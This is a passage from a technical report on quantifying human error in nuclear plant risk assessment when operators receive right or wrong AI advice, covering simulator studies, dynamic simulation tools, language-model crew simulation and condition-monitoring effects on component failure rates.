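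Bye's position implies that operators would respond to AI advice much as they respond to advice from conventional automation. Researchers could test this by comparing a language model with a rule-based aid of equal accuracy, letting each make its own typical mistakes and give its own explanations. If crews accepted wrong advice from both equally often, an analyst could reasonably use the same method and values for each. If crews accepted wrong advice more often from the language model, how the aid was built would matter even though the operator's role was the same.

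To test whether a single AI multiplier is adequate, researchers would need to try one tool on both easy and hard diagnoses. The multiplier would be adequate if the tool changed the error rate by the same proportion in both. If the tool reduced errors on hard diagnoses but added them on easy ones, the PRA would need separate branches for right and wrong advice.

Some of the necessary experiments could be small. Rating wrong advice as a "misleading" interface gives an HEP of about 0.5, while rating it as merely "poor" gives about 0.1. If the true value were 0.5, there would be an 83% chance that at least four of ten independent crews would fail. If it were 0.1, the chance would be only about 1%. Ten crews would therefore usually be enough to choose between the two ratings for the scenario tested, whereas confirming a small reduction in the rate of a rare error takes thousands of runs.

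Skill loss would take longer to study. Researchers could test operators without the tool, both before a plant introduces it and after a year or more of use, and compare them with a similar group that never had it. Real events could also help, since Skogstad and colleagues note that AI is much easier to include once the analyst knows what every system did. If analysts working separately kept finding causes that fitted none of the existing factors, that would favor adding new factors. If they found suitable factors but chose different ones for the same event, clearer instructions might be enough.

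## Getting the numbers from simulator studies

Simulator experiments are the obvious source for the missing values in the advice event tree. To fill it, researchers have to observe operators in three conditions: without the tool, with right advice and with wrong advice. If the error rates in these conditions are e₀, e₁ and e₂, then

b = e₀, r = 1 − e₁/e₀ and q = (1 − e₂)/(1 − e₀).

Suppose operators misdiagnose a difficult fault 30% of the time alone, 15% of the time with right advice and 65% of the time with wrong advice. Then b is 0.3, and q and r are both 0.5. The formulas assume that right advice never misleads an operator who was already right, and that wrong advice never rescues one who was wrong. Researchers can avoid these assumptions by asking operators for a diagnosis before the advice appears, but this makes them think about the problem first, which they might not do in a plant.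 The remaining value, f, has to come from tests of the tool, because researchers decide how often the advice is wrong in an experiment.

The medical experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) has the right structure. Each participant worked through twelve simulated emergencies, three of them without AI support. Across the other nine, the participant received twelve recommendations, nine right and three wrong.

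Many studies leave out the unaided condition. In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, all 50 images came with a suggestion, so the researchers compared wrong advice only with right advice. This comparison still gives a lower limit for q, since people do at least as well with right advice as they do alone. Dividing the radiologists' accuracy with wrong suggestions by their accuracy with right ones gives a limit of 0.55 for the very experienced and 0.25 for the inexperienced.

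### How little a dozen crews can show

Trained operators are hard to recruit, which is partly why the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, a research program, uses students. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 of the program's students with only 18 experts on the same simulator.

Suppose researchers test twelve crews, give each one wrong diagnosis, and see three crews accept it. The estimate of q is 0.75, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of crews that accept wrong advice runs from 5% to 57%. With b = 0.01, f = 0.99 and r = 0.5, the failure probability could be between 0.0056 and 0.0107. The results are therefore consistent with a tool that almost halves the operators' errors and with one that slightly increases them. If the tool is right 99.9% of the time, the range shrinks to between 0.0051 and 0.0056, so the small study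 is good enough.

Measuring r is harder because the operator has to be wrong to begin with. If unaided operators misjudge one fault in a hundred, researchers need about a thousand runs to observe ten mistakes. In practice they would have to use much harder faults, and then assume that operators who are wrong respond to advice the same way whether the fault is hard or easy.

Experiments in which no participant makes an error are also easy to overinterpret. In *AutoGraph* (2025), six graduate students followed procedures on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using a two-step verification card meant to prevent omissions. Nobody omitted a step, and the paper calls the card effective. But even if 39% of people would omit a step in such a session, there would be a 5% chance that none of the six participants did.

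### Licensed crews at Halden

Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, have run some of the few experiments on automation with licensed operators. In work published in 2021, they tested automation transparency with operating crews in three full-scope simulator experiments. In two, displays showed the workings of component-level automation, such as controllers, interlocks and protections. In the third, automation took control of the plant and carried out the procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Only the component-level displays improved performance, as Cheng and colleagues also report. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that component-level transparency led to faster responses to minor and major upsets.

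These results are hard to convert into q and r. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that experts in such field studies often supervise automation and step in when necessary, instead of accepting or rejecting separate pieces of advice. The Halden experiments are therefore more relevant to whether a crew takes over in time than to whether it believes a diagnosis.

Experiments in other fields match the advice tree more closely. The systematic review describes studies in which transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones, which corresponds to a higher r and a higher q. But a meta-analysis cited in *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that transparency also made people depend more on automation, although it greatly improved accuracy. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, also note that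 transparency can bias people toward agreeing with advice. If that bias dominates, r rises and q falls, and the benefit depends on how often the tool is right.

An analyst also could not give transparency a fixed multiplier, because the term covers more than one condition. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes automation whose workings the operator can see from automation so unobtrusive that the operator hardly notices it, though engineers call both "transparent". Boeing deliberately chose the unobtrusive kind for the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX accidents. The paper also reviews tests of the leading model of transparency, in which displays meant to have the same level of transparency had different contents. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on awareness were small or absent.

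### Whether more automation makes failures worse

According to the "lumberjack" model, more automation improves routine performance but makes people do worse when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. If this holds in control rooms, an analyst who credits a highly automated aid with better routine performance should also raise the HEP for the branch in which the aid fails.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. In an earlier exchange, they noted that only four of the 18 studies in the main meta-analysis behind the model included anyone other than students. One of those four used military personnel on tasks outside their expertise.

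Experts may cope better because they know the plant, have other alarms and can question one another. The experiment may also have been too small to detect the trade-off, and critics have warned against drawing broad conclusions from a handful of simulator studies with experts. Until more of these studies are done, an analyst has no good reason to assume that the penalty is zero, but should not simply copy its size from student experiments.

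Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, and proposed a classification that draws on operating experience. Components, software, automatic systems and operators can all contribute to real events. An experiment in which a computer gives one scripted wrong answer while every instrument works covers the "wrong output" branch, but not a failed sensor that misleads both the tool and the crew. Such a sensor failure can dominate the risk, as in the earlier example of a shared radiation monitor.

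### Computerized procedures that are sometimes wrong

The NRC has tested deliberately wrong automation in a simulated nuclear control room. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, describe two experiments in which a computerized procedure system evaluated each step for the participant. The participants were university students with no experience operating a plant. Each acted as a reactor operator, while two researchers played the rest of the crew.

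In the first experiment, 45 students worked through a modified procedure of 25 steps for a total loss of AC power. The automation was wrong on two of the steps. The students did the procedure once under management by consent, where they had to approve or override each result, and once under management by exception, where the automation went ahead unless they stopped it within a set time. They responded faster under management by exception, averaging 7.3 seconds instead of 8.8, but reported more time pressure. The measure of performance was reaction time, so the comparison does not show whether the students caught the two errors.

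In the second experiment, 31 students worked through 45 steps under management by consent. The output was wrong in six steps, including two of the 17 that involved checking an instrument or control and two of the 20 that involved approving a change in power. Students were correct on 94.4% of the checking steps and 97.3% of the power steps.

These averages combine steps with right and wrong output, but they still put an upper limit on how often students accepted wrong output. An accuracy of 94.4% on 17 checking steps means an average of 0.95 errors per run. Students therefore accepted between 0% and 47% of the wrong output, with 47% applying if every error was a failure to reject it. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 27% for the power steps.

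A separate measure, "automation dependence", does not narrow this range. Watkins and colleagues define it as the share of steps on which a participant followed the automation, but their formula for checking and power steps adds correct acceptances to correct rejections. On those steps, the measure therefore equals accuracy, and a student who rejects wrong output is counted as depending on the automation.

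Watkins and colleagues also conclude that occasional failures did little to reduce trust, because trust scores did not differ between an easier and a harder version of the task. But the automation made six errors in each version, so the comparison cannot show how the errors affected trust. Researchers would need a version without errors, or trust scores from before and after the first error.

### Four kinds of support in a formaldehyde plant

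Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested an AI aid on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. The analysis includes 87 of the 92 participants, most of whom were master's students in chemical engineering. One group had basic alarms and paper procedures. A second group also had a system that filtered out less important alarms, a third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both of these and the AI aid. The aid detected faults early, warned of their consequences and gave a short list of recovery steps suited to the situation.

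Each participant faced three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed in a methanol tank. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the participant had to switch to a slow backup. The third was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The participant had to keep the plant going for 18 minutes.

Compared with on-screen procedures alone, the AI aid led to faster reactions and recoveries in both tank scenarios and less serious consequences in the nitrogen scenario. The aided group also had better "overall performance" in both tank scenarios, but this is not separate evidence, because Amazu and colleagues defined performance in these scenarios by recovery time. In the cooling scenario, the only significant difference was that aided participants acknowledged more alarms.

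The error rates did not differ significantly between these two groups in any scenario (p = 1, 1 and 0.176). With 21 people in each group, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate only if the fall was very large, such as from 50% to 12%. A useful reduction is therefore still possible, but these results do not support an estimate of its size.

The only significant change in error rates came from the alarm filter, which reduced errors in the cooling scenario (p = 0.034). Amazu and colleagues compared error rates nine times, and if none of the aids had an effect, the chance of at least one such result would be as high as 37%. Even so, a plant that wants fewer errors during an alarm flood should probably test a simple filter before buying an AI adviser.

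None of the four groups received deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment gives no estimate of q.

### Recent studies with wrong AI advice

Studies outside process plants also provide evidence on q, but their figures need careful conversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a public sample of 1,592 with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

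These appear to be shares of all trials, whereas the event tree needs the share of wrong messages that people accept. If half of the messages were wrong, for example, 9% of trials would correspond to 18% of wrong messages. The experiment also covers only wrong advice that people follow, not problems they miss because the AI is silent, which may be just as dangerous in a plant.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's assessment. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 (9.6 among students). At those rates, the AI would improve accuracy overall even if it was right only 27% of the time. Operators who are right 99% of the time on their own can gain at most one point from correct advice. If wrong advice also lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points, the tool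 would have to be right at least 83% of the time to help overall. An analyst therefore cannot apply the overall benefit measured in medicine to plant operators, even if operators and radiographers are equally susceptible to bad advice.

Stein cites a larger vignette study of clinicians in 13 US states, in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. When the AI also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement from the explanations was not significant. This is a reason to be cautious about raising q just because a tool explains its answers.

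The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A value of q for one display and scenario may therefore be wrong for another.

### From measurements to failure probabilities

Most of these experiments did not measure the probability that a PRA needs. The table shows how an analyst could use each kind of result.

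| What researchers measure | Use in a PRA |
|---|---|
| Response time | Chance of running out of time, if the time limit is known |
| Workload | Supports a rating for stress or complexity, but does not give a probability |
| Awareness of the plant's state | Supports a rating for diagnosis, but does not give a probability |
| Diagnosis before and after advice | Direct estimates of b, q and r |
| Final state of the plant | HEP for that scenario, if enough runs fail |

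Time is the easiest of the indirect measures to convert. In the first of the NRC experiments, management by exception saved about 1.45 seconds per response, or about 36 seconds over 25 steps. In the earlier example of Korean crews with 25 minutes to isolate a ruptured tube, the same saving would lower the share of late crews from 4.8% to 3.1%. With a 35-minute limit, almost no crew would be late either way, so the saving would make no difference in the PRA.

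Workload is harder to use because it has no fixed relation to error. Students under management by exception responded faster but reported more time pressure. An analyst would lower the HEP based on speed alone but raise it based on the workload ratings alone.

### Students and licensed operators

Lin and colleagues support the use of students. On the same digital simulator, the students and the 18 experts did not differ significantly in overall workload or in most physical signs of it. But the researchers had simplified the tasks so that students would experience about the same workload as experts, and they did not compare errors or trust. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether students would be as likely as experts to notice that the tool has named the wrong steam generator.

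Other evidence suggests that results from student participants are pessimistic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not report it used experts on tasks that matched their own work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts doing realistic work did show the bias, it was much weaker.

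Without data from whole crews, an analyst has good reason not to lower the probability further to account for several people in the control room. If two operators each accepted 25% of wrong advice independently, both would accept it only 6% of the time, but their errors may not be independent. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag, although it did not test responses to wrong advice.

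### Expecting a failure, and trust that grows over months

People in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The NRC's students heard in training that the automation was not perfect, and it then made errors on 8% to 13% of steps. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. An operator might work for years with a tool that is right 99.9% of the time before seeing an error. Estimates of q from experiments with frequent errors are therefore likely to be too high for a reliable tool.

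Interviews do not solve this problem. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a flight simulator.

A more realistic experiment would give each crew a long run of correct advice followed by a single error. Each crew would provide only one observation, so estimating a q near 0.5 to within 0.1 would take about 96 crews. Researchers could get more observations by repeating the error, but a crew that has just caught one will check later advice more closely.

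Trust can also change after the experiment ends. Suppose q is 0.75 when a plant installs a tool with an f of 0.99, and falls to 0.3 after a year of good service. With b at 0.01 and r at 0.5, the failure probability rises from 0.0075 to 0.0120, which is worse than having no tool. If operators also became more willing to accept correction, and r rose to 0.8, the failure probability would be 0.0090, and the tool would still help slightly. A study that tracked only the acceptance of wrong advice could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the tool.

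Plants could collect some of this evidence during normal operation. Amazu and colleagues used records of alarms, displays and control actions to predict whether participants would succeed, partly because industrial control systems already store such data. Similar records could show whether, over time, operators open fewer displays before accepting the tool's advice. A decline would suggest that the value of q from the original experiment may be out of date, though the records would not provide a new value.

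### Whether nuclear data now exist

In April 2026, *Report 5* found no data from nuclear evaluations of AI. The NRC experiments only partly fill that gap, because the automation followed a script and did not learn from data, the operators were students, and neither experiment had an unaided condition. As of December 2026, there still appear to be no data on licensed crews who receive both right and wrong advice from a learned model.

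The display that Cho and Lee presented in July 2026 would be a good one to test first. When their AI detects an abnormal condition, a yellow panel shows the most likely fault and the number of the matching procedure. The operator has to select the panel to see the list of other candidates. The display can also show whether the plant meets the procedure's entry conditions and how much time remains before the reactor trips.

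An operator who never opens the list is in effect using a tool that gives a single answer, so researchers would have to record who opens it. They would also need runs in which the true fault is lower on the list or missing from it, and runs with a faulty sensor. These runs matter because Cho and Lee name faulty signals and unfamiliar scenarios among the known weaknesses of diagnostic AI. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers there similarly recommend that organizations test people and AI together when the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

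With 24 crews, such a test could not confirm an HEP of 0.01. Even if no crew failed, the upper 95% limit on the HEP would be 0.12. The test could still show whether crews accept wrong advice rarely or about half the time. If 12 of the 24 accepted it, the 95% interval would run from 0.29 to 0.71, which would rule out the optimistic values an analyst might otherwise assume.

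## Simulating the crew, the automation and the plant together

The event trees for AI advice treat the advice as a single message that is either right or wrong. In a real accident, a tool may update its answer every few seconds, and the crew may be busy with alarms when the answer changes. The crew's actions also change the plant, which changes the readings the tool uses for its next piece of advice. Suppose a tube breaks in steam generator A, but the tool identifies B and the crew isolates B. The pressure and water level in B then change, and the new readings might lead the tool to the right answer or reinforce its wrong diagnosis.

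If an analyst drew branches for every message, with four outcomes each, ten messages would give more than a million paths. In dynamic PRA, a computer instead generates the paths by running models of the plant, the automation and the crew together. Sandt, Cohn and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analysis of PWR Station Blackout Sequence Using MELCOR* that analysts using a static PRA specify the order of events in advance, often by expert judgment. In a dynamic PRA, the order follows from the simulated accident.

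### One run, step by step

A simulation of a tube rupture with an AI adviser could work like this:

1. The computer draws random values for the size of the break, any sensor faults and the crew's working speed.
2. The plant model calculates pressures, water levels and radiation for the next few seconds.
3. The automation model receives these values as the sensors would report them, faults included, and produces advice.
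4. The operator model takes in the alarms and the advice, spends a random amount of time on the current task, and then accepts the advice, checks it or ignores it.
5. If the operator closes a valve or starts a pump, the plant model continues from the new state.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the crew has isolated the leaking generator or run out of time.

The computer does this thousands of times with new random values and counts the failures. If 110 of 10,000 runs fail, the estimated failure probability is 0.011, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.013. The analyst can enter this estimate in an ordinary PRA as the HEP for that human failure event without changing the rest of the model. The interval covers only the random variation between runs. If the simulated operator accepts wrong advice less often than real operators do, more runs will narrow the interval but won't correct the estimate.

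In step 3, the analyst can run the actual AI software instead of assuming a fixed accuracy, such as 99%. The software's errors then occur in the situations that cause them, including those in which a faulty sensor also misleads the crew. But developers often train such tools on simulators, and a tool trained on the plant model used in the simulation would look more accurate there than it would be in the plant.

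### HUNTER and its task timings

INL's HUNTER is a virtual operator that works through a plant's written procedures. In *Software Implementation and Demonstration of the Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology* (Boring, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022), each procedure step consists of small standard tasks. The timings come from operators in INL's simulator, and the error probabilities come from the 1983 handbook that Lee, Kim and Seong also used.

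| Task in the control room | Time, 5th to 95th percentile | Basic error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a reading | 2.4 to 30 seconds | 0.001 |
| Operate a control | 1.3 to 65 seconds | 0.001 |
| Give an instruction | 3.4 to 41 seconds | 0.003 |
| Decide with a procedure | 2.6 to 153 seconds | 0.001 |
| Decide without a procedure | No value | 0.01 |

An analyst could use these tasks to model a crew checking AI advice. Reading the advice, looking at three instruments and making a decision with a procedure would take about a minute and a half on average. If the instruments contradict the advice, however, the crew may have no procedure for deciding which to believe, and decisions made without a procedure are the only kind with no timing. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park, 2025) later studied the timings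 using task definitions from both INL and KAERI.

Boring and colleagues linked HUNTER to RELAP5-3D, a program that calculates the flow of water and steam in a reactor. The plant model runs for as long as the operator's task takes, pauses to exchange information, then continues. In a demonstration, the virtual operator stopped a main coolant pump after 50 seconds, then kept checking a temperature and a flow rate until both met set criteria.

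The main test covered a tube rupture up to the point where the crew identifies the leaking generator. HUNTER averaged 391 seconds over 1,000 runs, compared with 370 for real crews at Halden. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is approximate because the 370 comes from subtracting roughly ten minutes for later steps from a longer recorded time.

In a harder version of the accident, the Halden crews took 894 seconds and HUNTER took 951. This is hardly a separate success, because the simulation multiplied its basic task times by 2.416, which is 894 divided by 370, making a close match almost guaranteed. A multiplier from a longer stretch of the same Halden task gave only 655 seconds. Both versions of the accident also replayed plant data from earlier crews, so the virtual operator's actions could not alter what happened. The test therefore supports HUNTER's timing of routine steps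 but does not cover how one wrong action leads to the next.

Boring and colleagues also propose a rule for adjusting error probabilities to the time left. The multiplier for a diagnosis is 0.01 if the crew has more than 30 minutes and more than twice the time it needs, but 1 if the crew has 30 minutes or less. In their example of a 50-second task in a 3,000-second window, starting at 1,200 seconds instead of 1,100 makes an error a hundred times more likely. An AI tool that saved those 100 seconds would seem to prevent 99% of diagnosis errors. An analyst who used this rule to credit a tool would need to replace the jump with a gradual change.

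INL has continued to develop the software, and Boring, Lew and colleagues (2024) wrote the *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER 3.0) User Guide*. HUNTER can now also read and control Rancor, a simplified plant simulator. None of the published demonstrations described here includes an AI adviser. An analyst could add one by giving the virtual operator the advice as another reading, but would also have to specify how often the operator believes it.

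### When checking the advice costs time

Jung and colleagues' Korean crews isolated the leaking generator in a mean of 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of three. Suppose an AI adviser reduces the mean to 17 minutes for crews that follow it at once, and is right 99% of the time. Checking the advice takes two minutes and catches 80% of wrong answers. A crew that catches one needs another five minutes to find the leak without the tool, and a crew that follows wrong advice fails. If the times are normally distributed, the failure probabilities are:

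| Time window | Follow the advice at once | Check it first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 27 minutes | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 30 minutes | 0.010 | 0.002 |

When crews have 25 minutes, checking the advice doubles the failure probability, because it makes more crews late than it saves from wrong advice. When they have 30 minutes, checking prevents more than three-quarters of the failures. The failure probability is the same with or without checking when they have a little over 26 minutes.

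In practice the window depends on the size of the break. Suppose it is 25 minutes in half of accidents and 30 in the other half. An analyst who used the average of 27.5 minutes would conclude that checking halves the failure probability, from 0.010 to 0.005. Calculating the probability separately for each kind of accident and then averaging gives 0.015 with checking and 0.012 without, so checking actually raises it. The probability would be lowest, at 0.008, if crews checked only when they had 30 minutes, but they would have to know how long they had.

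This example needs no simulator because the window is fixed before the crew acts. If isolating the wrong generator shortened the window, or a flood of alarms slowed the check, the analyst would need the plant and operator models to calculate the times.

### EMRALD, IDAC and operators with a memory

EMRALD, another INL program, represents people and equipment with state diagrams. An operator might move from "waiting" to "checking advice" to "isolating B", and each transition has a condition, probability or random delay. The program jumps from one event to the next instead of advancing in equal time steps. According to Boring and colleagues, EMRALD did not directly support HRA in 2022. In *An Approach to Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, Park, Boring and Ulrich propose a way to model human actions in EMRALD from plant procedures, and *Modeling FLEX Human Actions Using the EMRALD Dynamic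 Risk Assessment Tool* applies it to portable emergency equipment.

Neither application concerns AI advice, but an analyst could give an AI advisory tool its own EMRALD diagram, with states for right advice, wrong advice and no output. A change of state in that diagram would trigger events in the operator's diagram. EMRALD is therefore convenient for showing when advice arrives and what it interrupts, though the analyst still has to supply the probabilities.

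IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in Crew context), a crew model that Chang and Mosleh developed at the University of Maryland, represents operators' thinking in more detail. Each simulated operator filters incoming information, diagnoses the situation and acts, and memory and stress affect all three steps. The crew includes a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant. An AI adviser might fit the consultant's role, since the decision maker can accept or reject the consultant's advice, but no published IDAC analysis is known to include an AI adviser.

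Sandt and colleagues, at Ohio State University, built a related model of an operator managing a severe accident after a total loss of power. The operator's knowledge is a network of linked ideas. Each idea becomes more active when its neighbors are active:

new activation = previous activation + sum of (neighbor's activation × strength of the link).

The more active an idea is, the more likely the simulated operator is to think of it. The model received new plant data every ten minutes. In five runs with identical data, the simulated operator chose different actions at different times. In one run it called for containment sprays after 7 hours and 10 minutes, and in another after 11 hours.

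Software problems limited the link to one direction, so these choices never reached the plant model. Sandt and colleagues expect different outcomes once the choices do reach it. Repeating the experiment with an AI adviser could show whether early advice keeps a wrong idea active after the instruments begin to contradict it.

### People, AI and organizations in maintenance

*Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Illinois project that does put a learned tool inside the simulation. The tool advises on maintenance of pipes that slowly crack from corrosion and stress, and the loop runs over years.

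A physics model simulates crack growth in the pipes. A machine-learning model uses the simulation data to predict how quickly the pipes will deteriorate, and a second model turns the prediction into probabilities for the pipes' condition. The tool then recommends maintenance. A human performance model, based on IDHEAS-ECA, estimates how long the work takes and how likely technicians are to make a mistake. If technicians distrust the tool and skip a repair, the crack keeps growing, and the tool's next recommendation is for a more damaged pipe. The results feed into a PRA and into estimates of lost electricity production, so a manager could compare the safety and financial effects of a maintenance policy.

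Bui and colleagues add operators' trust in the AI and the AI's transparency to IDHEAS-ECA as new factors, and plan to set their weights from experiments on a plant simulator. One of IDHEAS-ECA's existing factors already partly covers transparency, so their claim that existing HRA methods lack both is too strong on that point. As of July 2026, the project had no quantitative risk results.

A second project by the same group did not involve AI, but it gives some idea of what to expect. It simulated fatigue cracks in an oil-line coupling on two emergency diesel generators over 40 years, in 12-hour steps. The probability of an imperfect repair contributed more to the uncertainty than the physics of the cracks. The simulation gave a much lower chance of shared failure for the coupling than industry data suggest for diesel generators as a whole. But the coupling accounted for only one of 52 recorded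 generator failures, so the overall common cause factor fell by 1.6%.

### Language models as crew members

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the crew. Three copies of the model play operators of different rank, with prompts that set their knowledge, authority and behavior under stress. In each round, the program reports what has happened in the plant and the agents speak in order of rank, each reading the whole conversation so far. Afterward, the same language model scores the conversation on measures such as the delay before the right diagnosis and how often the crew suppressed concerns.

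Xiao and colleagues replayed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A run passed if it met every historical criterion for its accident. Ten of 23 valid runs passed for Three Mile Island and ten of 19 for Chernobyl. Another eight runs did not produce a complete set of scores. All the failures came from one measure, the share of procedural decisions that were wrong, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring for the failures because the other measures hardly differed between passing and failing runs. They therefore consider the pass rates a lower limit on how faithful the simulation is.

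The strongest result is the simulated delay at Three Mile Island, which averaged 134.8 minutes in the passing runs, compared with 138 in reality. However, a hidden moderator reviewed every round and privately corrected agents who departed from history, including any who reached the right diagnosis too early or challenged a superior too firmly. Each round represented about ten minutes, and the delay was between 130 and 140 minutes in all 23 valid runs. The moderator could have produced this agreement by holding the agents back until the historical moment. Its corrections could also explain why every valid run scored 100% for suppressed concerns.

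Xiao and colleagues reply that the moderator's notes never enter the shared conversation and that the notes stand in for the social pressures on real operators. But the agents receive the notes before they next speak, so the notes still affect the conversation that the model scores. In pilot runs without a moderator, the agents tended to recover too soon, so an unmoderated crew would make a plant look safer than it is. Using a moderator requires someone to know beforehand how the accident unfolds, and nobody knows that for a future accident involving an AI adviser.

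The simulation has no AI adviser, and plant events follow a fixed timeline whatever the crew decides. A more demanding test would turn off the moderator and include accidents that real crews handled well, to see whether the agents could distinguish them from accidents that crews handled badly.

### More realism, more unknown numbers

In the advice event tree, the chance that an operator resists wrong advice is a single number, q. In a simulation, q could depend on workload, trust and whether the previous advice was right. With three levels of workload, three of trust and two possibilities for the previous advice, q would have 18 values. Measuring each to within 0.1 could take about 96 crews, or more than 1,700 in all. Assuming the three influences act separately would reduce the 18 values to six, but researchers would have to test that assumption.

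HUNTER's developers propose using virtual operators to address the shortage of data. In *Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)*, Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2025) argue that experiments with people can never cover every situation that new automation might create. Simulations with a virtual operator can cover thousands of these situations and flag those that lead to trouble. Researchers can then test the flagged situations with real operators, whom Boring and colleagues still regard as the gold standard.

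Screening with HUNTER is a good way to find steps that take too long or procedures that reach no resolution, but it is less convincing for automation bias. HUNTER follows a scripted path and contains no machine learning, so its simulated operator will accept wrong advice only as often as the programmers decide. If they set that rate too low, the screening will miss the situations that most need testing with people.

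Rancor could supply some of the missing values. *Rancor-HUNTER* presents the simplified simulator as a practical way to collect large samples, which full-scope studies rarely provide. Boring and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which students using Rancor performed much like professional operators on more realistic simulators. Analysts would still have to check the values of q in a smaller study with licensed crews, as with the NRC's student experiments.

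Even before those values exist, a simulation can show which of them matter. In the timing example, suppose crews that check the advice catch only 40% of wrong answers instead of 80%. With a 25-minute window, their failure probability rises by just 9%, because most failures come from running out of time. With a 30-minute window, it almost triples. Researchers with only a few crews should therefore measure how long the check takes if the window is 25 minutes, and how often crews catch wrong advice if it is 30.

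## Using machine-learning condition monitoring to adjust component failure rates

Many machine-learning tools in plants monitor pumps, valves and sensors during ordinary operation and alert maintenance engineers to developing faults, rather than advising a crew during an accident. Such a tool affects the PRA through the equipment failure rates at the bottom of the fault trees. It could lower a component's average failure rate, replace the average with one that changes with the component's condition, or let the plant change how often it tests and maintains the component.

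### Updating the average rate

Analysts normally start from a generic failure rate, estimated from the records of many plants, and update it with their own plant's records. They treat the generic knowledge as if it consisted of *a* failures in T₀ hours. If the plant then records *n* failures in T hours, Bayes' rule gives

updated rate = (a + n) / (T₀ + T).

This assumes a constant failure rate and a gamma distribution for the analyst's uncertainty about it. Johnson and Ma's tube-rupture frequency follows the same formula with a = 0.5 and T₀ = 0.

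Suppose the generic knowledge about a standby pump is equivalent to observing two failures in 200,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. A plant installs a monitoring tool on four such pumps and has no failures in five years, which is 175,200 pump-hours. The updated rate is 2/375,200, or 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just over half the original.

The tool may not have caused the lower failure rate. Four unmonitored pumps with the original rate would have a 17% chance of going five years without a failure, and the 90% interval for the updated rate, from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, includes the original rate. If the tool prevented 43% of failures, researchers would need about 740 pump-years with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. One plant could not collect that much data, but a group of plants with 150 monitored pumps could in about five years.

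The plant's failure records since the monitoring tool was installed already reflect any benefit from it. An analyst who updates the failure rate with those records and then applies a separate reduction for monitoring counts that benefit twice.

### A standby pump with monthly tests

When records are too sparse, the analyst can estimate the effect of monitoring from the factors that determine it. For example, if a standby pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the plant tests it every 720 hours, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. The pump's unavailability, the chance that it will not work when needed, is therefore 10⁻⁵ × 720/2 = 0.0036.

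Suppose that 60% of a pump's failures give warning, the tool detects 80% of the warnings, and the plant repairs 90% of those faults in time. The tool then prevents 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 43%, of the failures. But it raises two false alarms a year, and each time the plant takes the pump out of service for 24 hours to inspect it. That adds 48/8,760, or about 0.0055, to the pump's unavailability.

| Case | Unavailability |
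|---|---|
| No monitoring tool | 0.0036 |
| Tool with no false alarms | 0.0020 |
| Two false alarms a year, pump out for 24 hours each time | 0.0075 |
| Two false alarms a year, pump out for 2 hours each time | 0.0025 |

With the longer inspections, the pump is unavailable twice as often as it was without the tool. The gain from prevented failures is worth less than 14 hours of downtime a year, so one 24-hour false alarm a year would cancel it.

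Without the tool, this pump would fail about once in 11 years, and the tool would give a true alarm about once in 24 years. Engineers would therefore see about 48 false alarms for every true one. They might reasonably begin to ignore them all, in which case the 90% repair rate would be too optimistic.

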